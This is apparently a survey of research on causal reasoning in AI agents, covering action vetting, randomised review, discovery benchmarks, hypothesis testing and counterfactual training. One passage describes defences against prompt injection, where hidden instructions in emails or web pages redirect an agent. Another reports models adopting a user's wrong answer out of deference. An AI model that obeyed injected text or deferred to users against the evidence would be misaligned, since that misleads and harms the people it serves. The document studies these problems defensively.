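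After finding a conflict, CIVeX can refuse the action or decide again using the trial. Refusing can block good actions, because a trial with 500 observations also detects biases too small to change the decision. At a confounder strength of 1.0, the test flagged 547 of 554 approvals even though the wrong graph did no harm. Deciding again worked better in that case. With the reversed arrow, however, CIVeX repeated its original error when it decided again, until Rovai made it ignore the graph and compare the trial's averages directly.

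Checking approvals doesn't recover the good actions that CIVeX wrongly rejects. In the table below, the checks rerun the decision after a conflict and block any approved action that has no available trial.

| Graph and checks | Trials per 1,050 actions | False acceptances (%) | Good actions never taken (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 741 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 2.27 |
| Missing arrow, no checks | 0 | 15.3 | 97.1 | 0.35 |
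| Missing arrow, approvals checked | 127 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 1.10 |
| Missing arrow, approvals and half of rejections checked | 451 | 0.0 | 59.3 | 1.74 |
| Missing arrow, approvals and all rejections checked | 741 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 2.27 |

Making CIVeX safe took 127 trials, and recovering the lost benefits took another 614. Together, that is as many trials as the correct graph required from the start. Someone who monitors only the actions that run will miss the lost benefits, because a wrongly rejected action leaves no bad outcome to investigate. The defence also needs trials that use few resources and can be reversed, so it can't protect the irreversible actions for which mistakes matter most.

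### Other ways to judge actions by their causes

Some systems use causal scores to choose or block an agent's actions without estimating the actions' effects from a given graph. *CausalPlan* (2025), for example, learns scores for how strongly states and past actions lead to the next action, then uses these scores to adjust the probabilities of a model's candidate actions.

*AttriGuard* (2026) defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. It examines what caused the agent to propose an action by checking whether the user's request would still justify the action if the outside text could supply facts but not instructions. It could therefore approve a legitimate request with bad consequences. CIVeX instead checks whether an action will help, so it could approve a harmless payment that an attacker had requested.

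Causal influence alone is a poor guide to whether an action is authorised. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the invoice's contents should influence the payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found no cutoff on a single causal score that cleanly separated authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Cutoffs that never flagged an authorised action in the tests caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with a Llama model and 18 of 48 with a Gemma model.

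### Randomising inside an agent's own runs

A developer can often randomise part of what an agent does, such as whether to review an action before it runs, even when nobody can run a trial of the final action.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, did this with agents serving simulated customers of an online shop. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, chance decided whether it ran directly or went to a stronger model, which could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because later calls also went to review at random, one set of runs gave evidence about many kinds of call. The effect of a review at step t is

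E[Y | history, review at t] − E[Y | history, no review at t],

where Y is whether the agent completes the task. Chance set the review, so the two averages are comparable without a causal graph.

For an agent using the small model GPT-5 nano, reviews clearly helped with cancelling orders and changing items, but their effect on payment changes was uncertain. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviews of read-only calls had almost no effect overall but helped when the agent looked up account details. Sawarni and colleagues also used 2,280 randomised runs to predict how well nine review policies would work, such as reviewing only one kind of call. When they tested each policy directly, the estimate fell within the predicted range for eight of the nine. The predictions rely on extra modelling assumptions, and the study tested many groups of calls without correcting for chance findings.

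Randomising also helps when the records contain no examples of a choice. Many agents keep notes from earlier conversations and retrieve a few for each new question. If an agent never retrieves a certain note, deleting it changes nothing in the logs, so the note looks useless even if it holds the answer to a future question. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, write the value of a note as

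value = P(the agent retrieves it) × its effect when retrieved.

If the probability is zero, the value is also zero, whatever the effect would have been. This breaks the third assumption behind CIVeX's guarantee. On two tests of long-term memory, the probability was zero for 54% and 67% of the notes that the agent needed.

Behnam and Wang's solution is to reserve a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen notes. With two places, 90 questions and 32 notes, a balanced schedule shows each note five or six times. The system then compares answers with and without each note. Given one needed note and one unneeded note, it ranked the needed one higher 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual method. This rose to 78% when the system estimated a note's value for a single question, but those estimates did not predict which notes would help with new questions.

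## Finding a cause through a series of experiments

A trial can show whether an action helps, but someone has to propose the action first. CIVeX's "experiment" verdict, for example, calls for a trial of a single named action. When a greenhouse's yield drops and any of 25 settings could be the cause, the agent has to choose what to try, read the result and use it to plan the next experiment.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such problems in simulated worlds. In one part, ACED-Repair, the agent has to find out what is wrong with a system and fix it. In the other, ACED-Query, it answers questions that already state which causes and effects to compare.

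### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

The systems in ACED-Repair include greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards. A structural causal model, hidden from the agent, determines the result of every experiment. The agent reads a problem report that lists about 25 controls it can set and 26 signals it can measure. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause of the loss. Others relieve only a symptom, do harm or do nothing.

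The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. On each turn it can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, run code on its data, or give its final answer.

In one greenhouse, the irrigation system delivers 12.1 pulses of water a day, well below the best rate of 25.6. This keeps the plants from getting micronutrients, which damages their leaves and holds the yield to about 690 grams per square metre per week. Dead leaf tissue is the measurable sign of the damage. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also vary with yield, but only because a hidden confounder, the planting cohort, affects all three. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield when their dose exceeds a certain level.

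An efficient investigation might go like this:

1. Measure a batch. Canopy temperature, soil moisture and dead leaf tissue all vary with yield, so the agent has suspects but no cause.
2. Change controls one at a time, up and down. More frequent irrigation raises the yield and reduces the leaf damage.
3. Search for the dose. The agent tries 18, 24 and 30 pulses a day and finds that the yield peaks somewhere in the middle.
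4. Recommend about 25 pulses a day, name dead leaf tissue as the sign of the hidden cause, and list temperature and moisture as decoys.

The names in each world are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' roles at random. An agent that relies on what it knows about greenhouses will often be wrong, so agents have to experiment. This makes the task harder than many real repairs, where an expert could immediately rule out most of the 25 controls.

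The benchmark scores a recommended fix â by simulating it on the hidden model:

benefit = (U(â) − U(no change)) / (U(a*) − U(no change)),

where U is the expected value of the true objective and a* is the best fix that an exhaustive search found among single controls and combinations of up to three. A fix passes at 0.9 or more. In the greenhouse, the best setting raises the yield to about 1,040, a gain of 350. A setting that reached 900 would recover only 210 / 350 = 0.6 of it and fail. To be accepted, an answer also needs a mostly correct account of the cause, the decoys and the direction in which each lever works.

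Each world has one of nine causal structures, which mislead an agent in different ways. The table shows how often three models found a passing fix. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol come from three runs on 54 worlds, and those for Claude Opus 5.5 from one run on all 540.

| What makes the world difficult | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6.1 Sol (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that merely shares a cause with the outcome looks like the cause | 61 | 61 | 53 |
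| The records leave out some units because of a filter | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Both too little and too much of the fix fail | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
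| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows together show three successes in 192 attempts. In worlds with two causes, agents rarely recommended a fix for both. If each cause accounts for half of the loss, fixing one brings a clear improvement, and an agent that mistakes this for the full solution stops at a benefit of 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the exact policy for the subgroups in three worlds, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause.

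### Where the investigations stop

Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra gave an accepted answer in an average of 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models did so in fewer than 4%.

Chen and colleagues could use the hidden model to grade any experiment as if it were the final answer, so they could see how far each investigation got. The next table covers only each model's first run, so its last column differs slightly from the averages.

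| Model | Tested a true lever on its own (%) | Also in the helpful direction (%) | Ran a working fix (%) | Recommended a working fix (%) | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
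| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that affected the problem, but often failed to fix the problem with it. Most of their failed answers left out a second control that was needed or changed a control by the wrong amount. Claude Opus 5.5 more often missed the first control or moved it in the wrong direction. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they seldom failed to recognise success, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause.

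Testing controls one at a time can't reveal two that work only in combination. There are 300 possible pairs of 25 controls, so an agent with 15 experiments has to use its earlier results to decide which pairs to try.

### More memory, more experiments and a simple program

By default, the agent sees on each turn its last result and the notes it wrote on the previous turn. It can reach older results only through those notes or by running code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the whole conversation instead, the acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% for GPT-6 Astra and from 4% to 19% for the small model Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 5.5 found a working fix in 52% of worlds, up from 39%, but did not explain the cause any better. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change.

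With 30 experiments instead of 15, Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30%. With eight, its share of working fixes fell from 39% to 26%, although that drop could be due to chance. All these comparisons are rough, because GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds with nothing changed.

A short program with no language model found working fixes almost as often as the best agent. It measures one batch, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, and tests the top three in both directions. Then it searches for the best dose of the one or two that helped most. It fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 53%. On all 540 worlds, it fixed 52.8%, above Claude Opus 5.5's 36.5%.

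This is surprising, because the worlds are designed so that fixes chosen from correlations fail. But the program uses correlations only to decide what to test, and if a correlation has the wrong sign, the test in the other direction reveals it. Unlike the agents, the program also selects controls by their exact identifiers and keeps every result. Like the agents, it did poorly on worlds with two causes or subgroups, and it fixed none of them. It also explained the causes poorly. An agent could reasonably leave the routine search to a program like this and work on what remains unexplained.

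### When the question names the test

In a typical ACED-Query task, the agent must find which change to a screening programme would detect disorders earlier without causing more false alarms. The task specifies both outcomes to measure, so the agent can try the candidate changes and compare the results. In one case, a wider panel of metabolic tests raised early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and left false alarms almost unchanged.

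The strongest agents do well even though they have only four turns. On the main set of 70 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with a design that separates planning, analysis and interpretation. On simpler yes-or-no questions, nine of the 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one agent design. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the main set but almost never repaired a system in the other part of the benchmark. It could use evidence when the question specified what to look for, but had trouble deciding what to look for on its own.

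GPT-6 Astra showed the reverse pattern. It led on repairs but scored at most 77% on the main set of questions, and only 41% with the design that suited Claude best. The two parts differ in format as well as content, so the gap between them is an imperfect measure of skill at choosing experiments. Some answers are also easy to guess, because an empty list is the right answer to seven of the ten questions that call for a list of causes or effects.

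Agents can draw the wrong conclusion even with a clear question and good data. In runs without a turn limit, agents had already produced strong evidence for the right answer in 35% of the failed attempts.

### Combining several tests without inflating the error rate

An agent that runs many experiments will sometimes see an effect by chance. Suppose it tests a false hypothesis up to five times, stopping at the first positive result, and each test has a 10% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the agent will accept the hypothesis with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

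A system called POPPER, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, keeps this probability at a chosen level α however many tests the agent runs. It repeats four steps:

1. Design. The agent starts from the null hypothesis, which says that the effect doesn't exist, and works out something else that must be true if the null is. It sees the names of the available tables and columns but not the data.
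2. Check relevance. A language model rates how strongly the null implies the statement to be tested, and the system discards weak proposals.
3. Run. A second agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true.
4. Combine. The system turns each p-value into a number called an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α.

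The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

If the null is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average e-value is ∫ κ p^(κ − 1) dp = 1. The product of the e-values then behaves like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each of a series of fair bets. The average balance stays at $1 whenever the gambler stops, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%. The agent can therefore look at each result before deciding whether to continue.

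Huang and colleagues give the example of a gene, ZAP70, that might regulate production of the immune signal interleukin-2. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes e = 0.5/√p. With α = 10%, the product of the e-values has to reach 10.

- The first test looks for physical interactions between the relevant proteins. It gives p = 1, so e = 0.5.
- The second looks for correlated gene activity across tissues. With p = 0.0088, e is 5.33 and the product rises to 2.67.
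- The third produces no p-value. The reported total implies that it counts as another 0.5, which cuts the product to 1.33.
- The fourth links rare variants of the gene to immune traits. With p = 0.00047, e is 23.1 and the product reaches about 30.8, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis.

This protection requires stronger evidence. A single test would need p = 0.0025 to reach 10, far stricter than the usual cutoffs. Two tests with p = 0.025 each would also just reach it.

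Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, so each success supports the agent's original idea. When its tests fail to reject the null, the agent's hypothesis is unproven, not refuted. BlackSwan instead uses a fixed list of suspicions to challenge the agent's own belief.

The experiments used three sets of hypotheses. One came from published research in six fields, and the other two were about genes that control the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. The false hypotheses came from shuffling the columns of the data. The table shows how often each method accepted false and true hypotheses when the target rate for accepting false ones was 10%.

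| Method | Accepted | Six fields (%) | Interleukin-2 (%) | Interferon-gamma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | False hypotheses | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| POPPER | True hypotheses | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | False hypotheses | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | False hypotheses | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 |

Nine computational biologists who tested the interleukin-2 hypotheses had error rates similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a real difference in error rates.

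The guarantee depends on relevant tests and valid p-values, and a weak model may produce neither. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Newer models can also use the wrong analysis. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.4 detected outliers in the data but still used an ordinary linear regression and reported an effect that wasn't there.

Shuffling the columns also makes the test easy, because it destroys every relationship in the data, including those due to confounders. In real records, a confounder could produce a tiny p-value for a false hypothesis. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) criticises POPPER for working only with existing databases, and argues that agents should also design new experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations. POPPER's method would allow this, since it accepts a valid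 p-value from any source.

POPPER combines several tests of one hypothesis, whereas the agent in the greenhouse has 25 controls to test. To keep the chance of any false alarm among them below 10%, it would have to test each at the 0.4% level, which raises the threshold for the product from 10 to 250.

### Choosing a test that narrows the possibilities

Combining results correctly doesn't help much if the tests are uninformative. Huang and colleagues examined 128 of POPPER's failures and attributed 28.1% to ineffective tests. Psychologists study how people choose tests with a blicket detector, a machine that switches on when the right objects are on it. The player has to find out which objects matter and how they combine.

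Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a version with four objects to people and to six language models. Under an OR rule, any one of the active objects switches the machine on. Under an AND rule, all of them have to be there. Four objects form 15 possible groups, and each group could follow either rule, so there are 30 hypotheses (or 32 with the cases in which no object is active). The information from a test, in bits, is

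log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after).

If all 30 are equally likely, it is possible to work out the best first test.

| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses that predict "on" | Hypotheses that predict "off" | Average information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 21 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 0.00 |

Putting all four objects on the machine teaches the player nothing, because the machine always switches on. The table also shows why AND rules take longer to find. Testing one active object in an OR world switches the machine on and leaves nine hypotheses, while in an AND world with two active objects the machine stays off and 21 remain.

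People found the full answer in 48 of 51 OR games and 34 of 51 AND games. GPT-5 solved all 24 of its OR games and 22 of 24 AND games, a higher rate than the average person's. Weaker models solved far fewer AND games than OR games. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved 24 OR games but only 8 AND games, and o4-mini solved 18 and 6. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models also reliably inferred OR rules but failed on AND rules. In the AND games that were solved, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests and people averaged 11.2, but the best people needed only 8.5.

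Another group of people proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. In AND games, only 12% identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who saw their own results and 45% of those who just watched. People learn most from an experiment when they know why it was worth running, and seeing results that don't match their plan can leave them worse off than having no plan. Samiei and colleagues didn't repeat this with models, but an agent that passes its experiments to other agents, or doesn't retain its reasons for running them, could plausibly have the same problem.

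*BoxingGym* (2025) extends the idea to experiments with uncertain outcomes. Each environment has hidden parameters θ with a prior distribution p(θ), and a simulator p(y | θ, d) that produces an outcome y when the agent chooses the design d. In a psychology experiment, for instance, d could be a question and y a participant's answer. The benchmark covers ten scientific domains and allows up to ten experiments in each. As *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains, it scores an agent in three ways:

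- how well the agent predicts new outcomes
- how much less informative its experiments were than the best of 100 random designs
- how well it can explain what it found to a novice

The second score separates poor experiments from poor conclusions. In two of the domains, however, a language model plays the human participants, so the agent studies that model's preferences rather than a known process. *Model Discovery Agent* leaves those two domains out of its tests for this reason.

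### Whether newer models still look for confirmation

Jhaveri and colleagues found a preference for confirming tests in the number game. This preference also matters with blicket detectors, where models that more often tested against their guesses also succeeded more often. A prompt to think in opposites raised Qwen3-32B's success rate with the detectors from 57% to 86% when it reasoned in writing, but raised QwQ-32B's only from 80% to 82%.

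A confirming test can refute a guess that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses categories of words that lead players to guess too narrowly. A player might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". Proposing three more vertebrates would always get a "yes".

Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding 75% of the rules, and only 27% of its tests were confirming. Models without reasoning training used confirming tests 66% to 82% of the time and found at most 41% of the rules. These games reward negative tests by design, so the gap would probably be smaller where guesses tend to be too broad. Stronger models also failed in a different way. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with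 the same letter.

In the most recent study, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had agents search documents to answer questions about invented people and events. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. So some models from 2026 still have the bias, while others show little sign of it in this setting. The cause may also be deference to the user, since hypotheses the agents came up with themselves had smaller and less consistent effects.

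Other starting conditions affected even the models that resisted the suggestion. When the first search result supported a wrong answer instead of the right one, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often. Xiao and Yu also gave agents a record of ten earlier searches along a dead end. Claude Opus 5 was 15 percentage points less likely to change strategy with this record than with a neutral one of the same length. Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 23.5% of runs, down from 87% with the neutral record. This matters for any long investigation, because an agent's own failed experiments fill its context in the same way.

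Even models from the same company differ in how they experiment. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has agents search for meaningful components inside a neural network. Claude Opus 5 compared about 80 candidates per task and wrote dedicated tests for its leading candidate before accepting or rejecting it. Claude Sonnet 5 compared about 14 and decided without such tests, yet the two models picked the experts' preferred component about equally often.

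None of these studies measured the bias in the GPT-6 models, but their record in ACED-Repair suggests that they are willing to try moving a lever in the opposite direction from the one the correlations point to. They also do well at broader discovery. In *Unsatz* (2026), a set of 80 simulated worlds for scientific discovery, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. Running more experiments doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek and Kimi used nearly as much of their budgets as GPT-6 Astra and solved about a third as many worlds.

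Telling agents to look for contrary evidence had mixed effects in Xiao and Yu's experiment. The instruction made Qwen3-Next open documents against the user's suggested answer 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5 opened them hardly any more often, but its accuracy rose by 30.1 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Even without the instruction, MiniMax M2.5 had often read the contrary evidence and still given the user's wrong answer.

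## Training models on counterfactual and interventional tests

Prompting a model to look for contrary evidence doesn't always help, so developers can instead train the model, hoping it will test its beliefs without a prompt and act on what it finds.

Models can learn to run these tests in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods usually need tasks with known answers, which are scarce for counterfactual questions because nobody can observe what would have happened.

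### Programs with a hidden number

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) generate short Python programs that use a hidden number r. The model sees a program and the result of one run, then has to work out what that run would have returned for a different input. The researchers get the correct answer by running the code.

Suppose a program multiplies its input x by r, a whole number from 1 to 6, and returns the remainder after dividing by 6. When x was 2, it returned 4, so r must be 2 or 5. If x had been 3, it would have returned 0 if r is 2, or 3 if r is 5. The full answer is therefore "0 or 3", which a computer can confirm by trying every value of r.

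If the question reveals r, the model only has to run the program on a new input, which makes the question interventional. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that many tests described as counterfactual are this easier kind. Double counterfactual consistency is also one of these easier tests, since it states every detail of the problem it changes.

They also wrote word problems with a hidden quantity. In one, six catering trays cost $68 each, with 14% off the trays and an unstated service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. The task is to find what 11 trays would have cost. The six discounted trays come to $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents per tray, so 11 trays would have cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the hidden quantity was given and 68.6% when it wasn't.

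For training, Vashishtha and colleagues used only programs built from if-else statements. They fine-tuned models to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded a model only when it listed exactly the right set of answers. The table shows how often each model did so, in percent.

| Model | Short if-else (as in training) | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
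|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| with fine-tuning | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| with reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| with fine-tuning | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| with reinforcement learning | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| with fine-tuning | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
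| with reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no extra training | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| The DeepSeek model | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |

Reinforcement learning carried over better than fine-tuning to every new kind of program. It also improved all three models on the word problems, although they had trained only on code, while fine-tuning did not help there. On code, fine-tuned models still improved on longer programs and on programs with three hidden numbers, but the two larger models got slightly worse on while loops. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalises poorly, which is a little strong given the gains on code.

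The models' written reasoning suggests why. A judge model, o4-mini, rated whether each solution first inferred the hidden number and then recomputed the result. Models trained by reinforcement learning followed this plan on new programs but often made arithmetic mistakes. Fine-tuned models tended to abandon it when inferring the hidden number became difficult. Some tried every possible value, and others picked one, explaining that the problem would otherwise be too complex.

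Even the better method left most while-loop problems unsolved. The trained models are small and date from 2025, and o4-mini solved 74.4% of those problems without this training, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The difference between the two training methods is more likely to hold for newer models.

### Simulators that grow during training

Templates limit how complex such programs can become. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) has a language model build a structural causal model in code, adding one variable at a time and checking after each addition that the program still works. The simulator can compute answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals. It can also provide exercises in which the model in training infers the noise from the outcomes or the outcomes from the noise.

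Many of the variables have meaningless four-letter names, so the model can't rely on what it knows about medicine or physics. The system also translates simulators into ordinary prose to produce written problems whose answers a program has computed. To check a translation, it turns the prose back into code and compares that code with the original.

Building in small steps makes the simulators more reliable. When Qwen2.5-7B turned a clinical stroke scale into code step by step, the result passed all the checks and matched a reference version in 52 of 100 trials, compared with 20 when it wrote everything at once. For two small medical networks, building step by step raised the figure from 69 to 84 and from 51 to 74.

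Training on the meaningless systems improved models' answers about medical systems they had not seen, about systems described in prose, and on other researchers' benchmarks. Starting with small simulators and moving to larger ones helped, especially on complex systems. A model could also improve by training on simulators it had built itself. Astorga and colleagues found that their trained models did better than larger models from the same family that had not had this training.

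In both projects, though, the model learns to calculate from rules given in the question, whereas the hard part with the dinner bill was choosing what to read. Neither project tested the model as an agent.

### Crediting one step of a long task

An agent can learn from the results of whole tasks, but a single score at the end of a long task doesn't show which actions mattered. Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, proposed CVT-RL, a system that estimates how much a step contributed. It deletes or replaces the step, or alters a piece of evidence or a tool's reply, and has a frozen copy of the agent finish the task. Training then rewards the step according to the change in verified success.

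CVT-RL averaged 78.9% success across long question answering, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and web tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute reached 71.8%, and another method with the same counterfactual information reached 75.4%.

A rewritten version of the paper has a different method and more cautious results. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, no longer delete steps to calculate the reward. Their new system, PCCC-RL, compares the agent's action with another action that it could have taken at the same moment:

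1. Restore the environment to its state just before the action.
2. Run the chosen action, let a frozen copy of the agent finish the task, and record the score Y⁺, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Restore the state again, run the alternative, let the same frozen copy finish, and record Y⁻.
4. Subtract, so that D = Y⁺ − Y⁻.

One such difference is noisy, but its average is the action's credit,

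Δ = E[Y | h, do(a)] − E[Y | h, do(a⁰)],

where h is the history so far, a is the chosen action and a⁰ is an alternative drawn at random.

Replaying every action would take too much computing, so a trained predictor first gives each action an estimated credit d. The system then replays the action with a known probability q and corrects the estimate:

credit = d + (S / q)(D − d),

where S is 1 if the system replays the action and 0 if it doesn't.

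Here is how that works for three steps of the dinner task, with invented numbers. Success means the right guests receive the right requests.

| Step | d | q | Y⁺ and Y⁻ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the invitation | 0.1 | 0.20 | no replay | 0.1 |
| Search the guests' messages | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1 and 0 | 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) / 0.50 = 1.8 |
| Read the bill a second time | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 and 1 | 0.3 + (0 − 0.3) / 0.25 = −0.9 |

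The search gets the most credit because the agent fails without it. The second reading gets −0.9, even though it did no harm, to offset the 0.3 it wrongly gets when the system doesn't replay that step. It gets 0.3 three quarters of the time and −0.9 one quarter of the time, which averages to zero. The search is equally likely to get 0.2 or 1.8, which averages to 1, the correct credit if the agent always succeeds with the search and always fails without it.

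The average is right however poor the predictor is, but the variance is not:

Var(credit) = Var(D) / q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)².

When a prediction is bad and the replay probability q is small, corrections are rare but huge. At q = 0.05, the smallest value the system normally allows, replaying the message search would give that search a credit of 16.2. In one analysis of 16,000 decisions, the top 1% accounted for about 26% of the total weight in the update. The system therefore replays an action more often when its prediction is likely to be wrong, when the action has a large influence on the update, and when the replay is short.

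The alternative must not depend on the action it is compared with. Suppose the system always compared a message search with a reworded message search, and a rereading of the invitation with another rereading. Searching and rereading would both score about zero, and the agent would never learn that searching the messages is better. In one experiment, letting the alternative depend on the chosen action lowered the success rate by 1.5 percentage points.

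### How well step-by-step credit works

Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B mainly to answer questions that require facts from several passages. The agent can search, read a passage, use a tool to check whether a text supports a claim, or give its answer. It succeeds only if both the answer and the list of supporting passages are right. The table compares four ways to train it, including C3, an earlier method that also replays actions but uses the differences directly, without a predictor. The first three columns show scores for question answering and the last three for interactive tasks, all out of 100.

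| Training signal | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 51.8 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| Predicted credit, learned from replays | 52.5 | 33.0 | 50.4 | 71.9 | 67.9 | 63.7 |
| C3 | 55.8 | 35.9 | 52.4 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 66.2 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7 | 36.8 | 52.2 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 65.6 |

PCCC-RL clearly beat training on the final result in question answering, but it led C3 by less than a point on two question sets and trailed it slightly on the third. C3 also did better on two of the three interactive tasks. Those results come from only three training runs each and vary by several points between runs, so they don't show which method is better for agents. Replaying actions isn't enough by itself, because the agent trained on predicted credit also had replays and gained little over training on the final result. C3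 and PCCC-RL did better, and both use the measured differences directly in the update.

The agent improved mainly at listing the evidence for its answers. On HotpotQA, it gave a correct answer with an incomplete list of passages 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% when it trained on predicted credit.

The replays roughly doubled the compute needed for the same amount of practice on real tasks. With the largest budget compared on MuSiQue, PCCC-RL scored 36.8, below both C3 (37.6) and a version that replayed actions uniformly (39.5). The method also depends heavily on accurate scoring. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels during training, the MuSiQue score fell to 30.2, about the same as the score from training on predicted credit with the same errors.

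Training also needs an environment that software can restore exactly, which rules out most live services. The question-answering tools here ran on a local machine, and nearly 40,000 restorations produced no mismatch. COUNTERMEM also needs this kind of environment, but it stores the tested corrections in a memory and does not change the model's weights.

### Rewarding a model for questioning its own answer

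Other methods never replay an action and have the model criticise its own reasoning. Parab (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, has a model solve a problem, ask "What if this step is wrong?" about its solution, and write one to three alternative solutions. Each solution earns a reward of

R = correct + 0.7 × repair − 0.2 × drift.

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer. "Repair" is 1 if the first solution was wrong and an alternative is right. "Drift" penalises alternatives that change the problem or contradict themselves. Training then reinforces solutions that score above their group's average.

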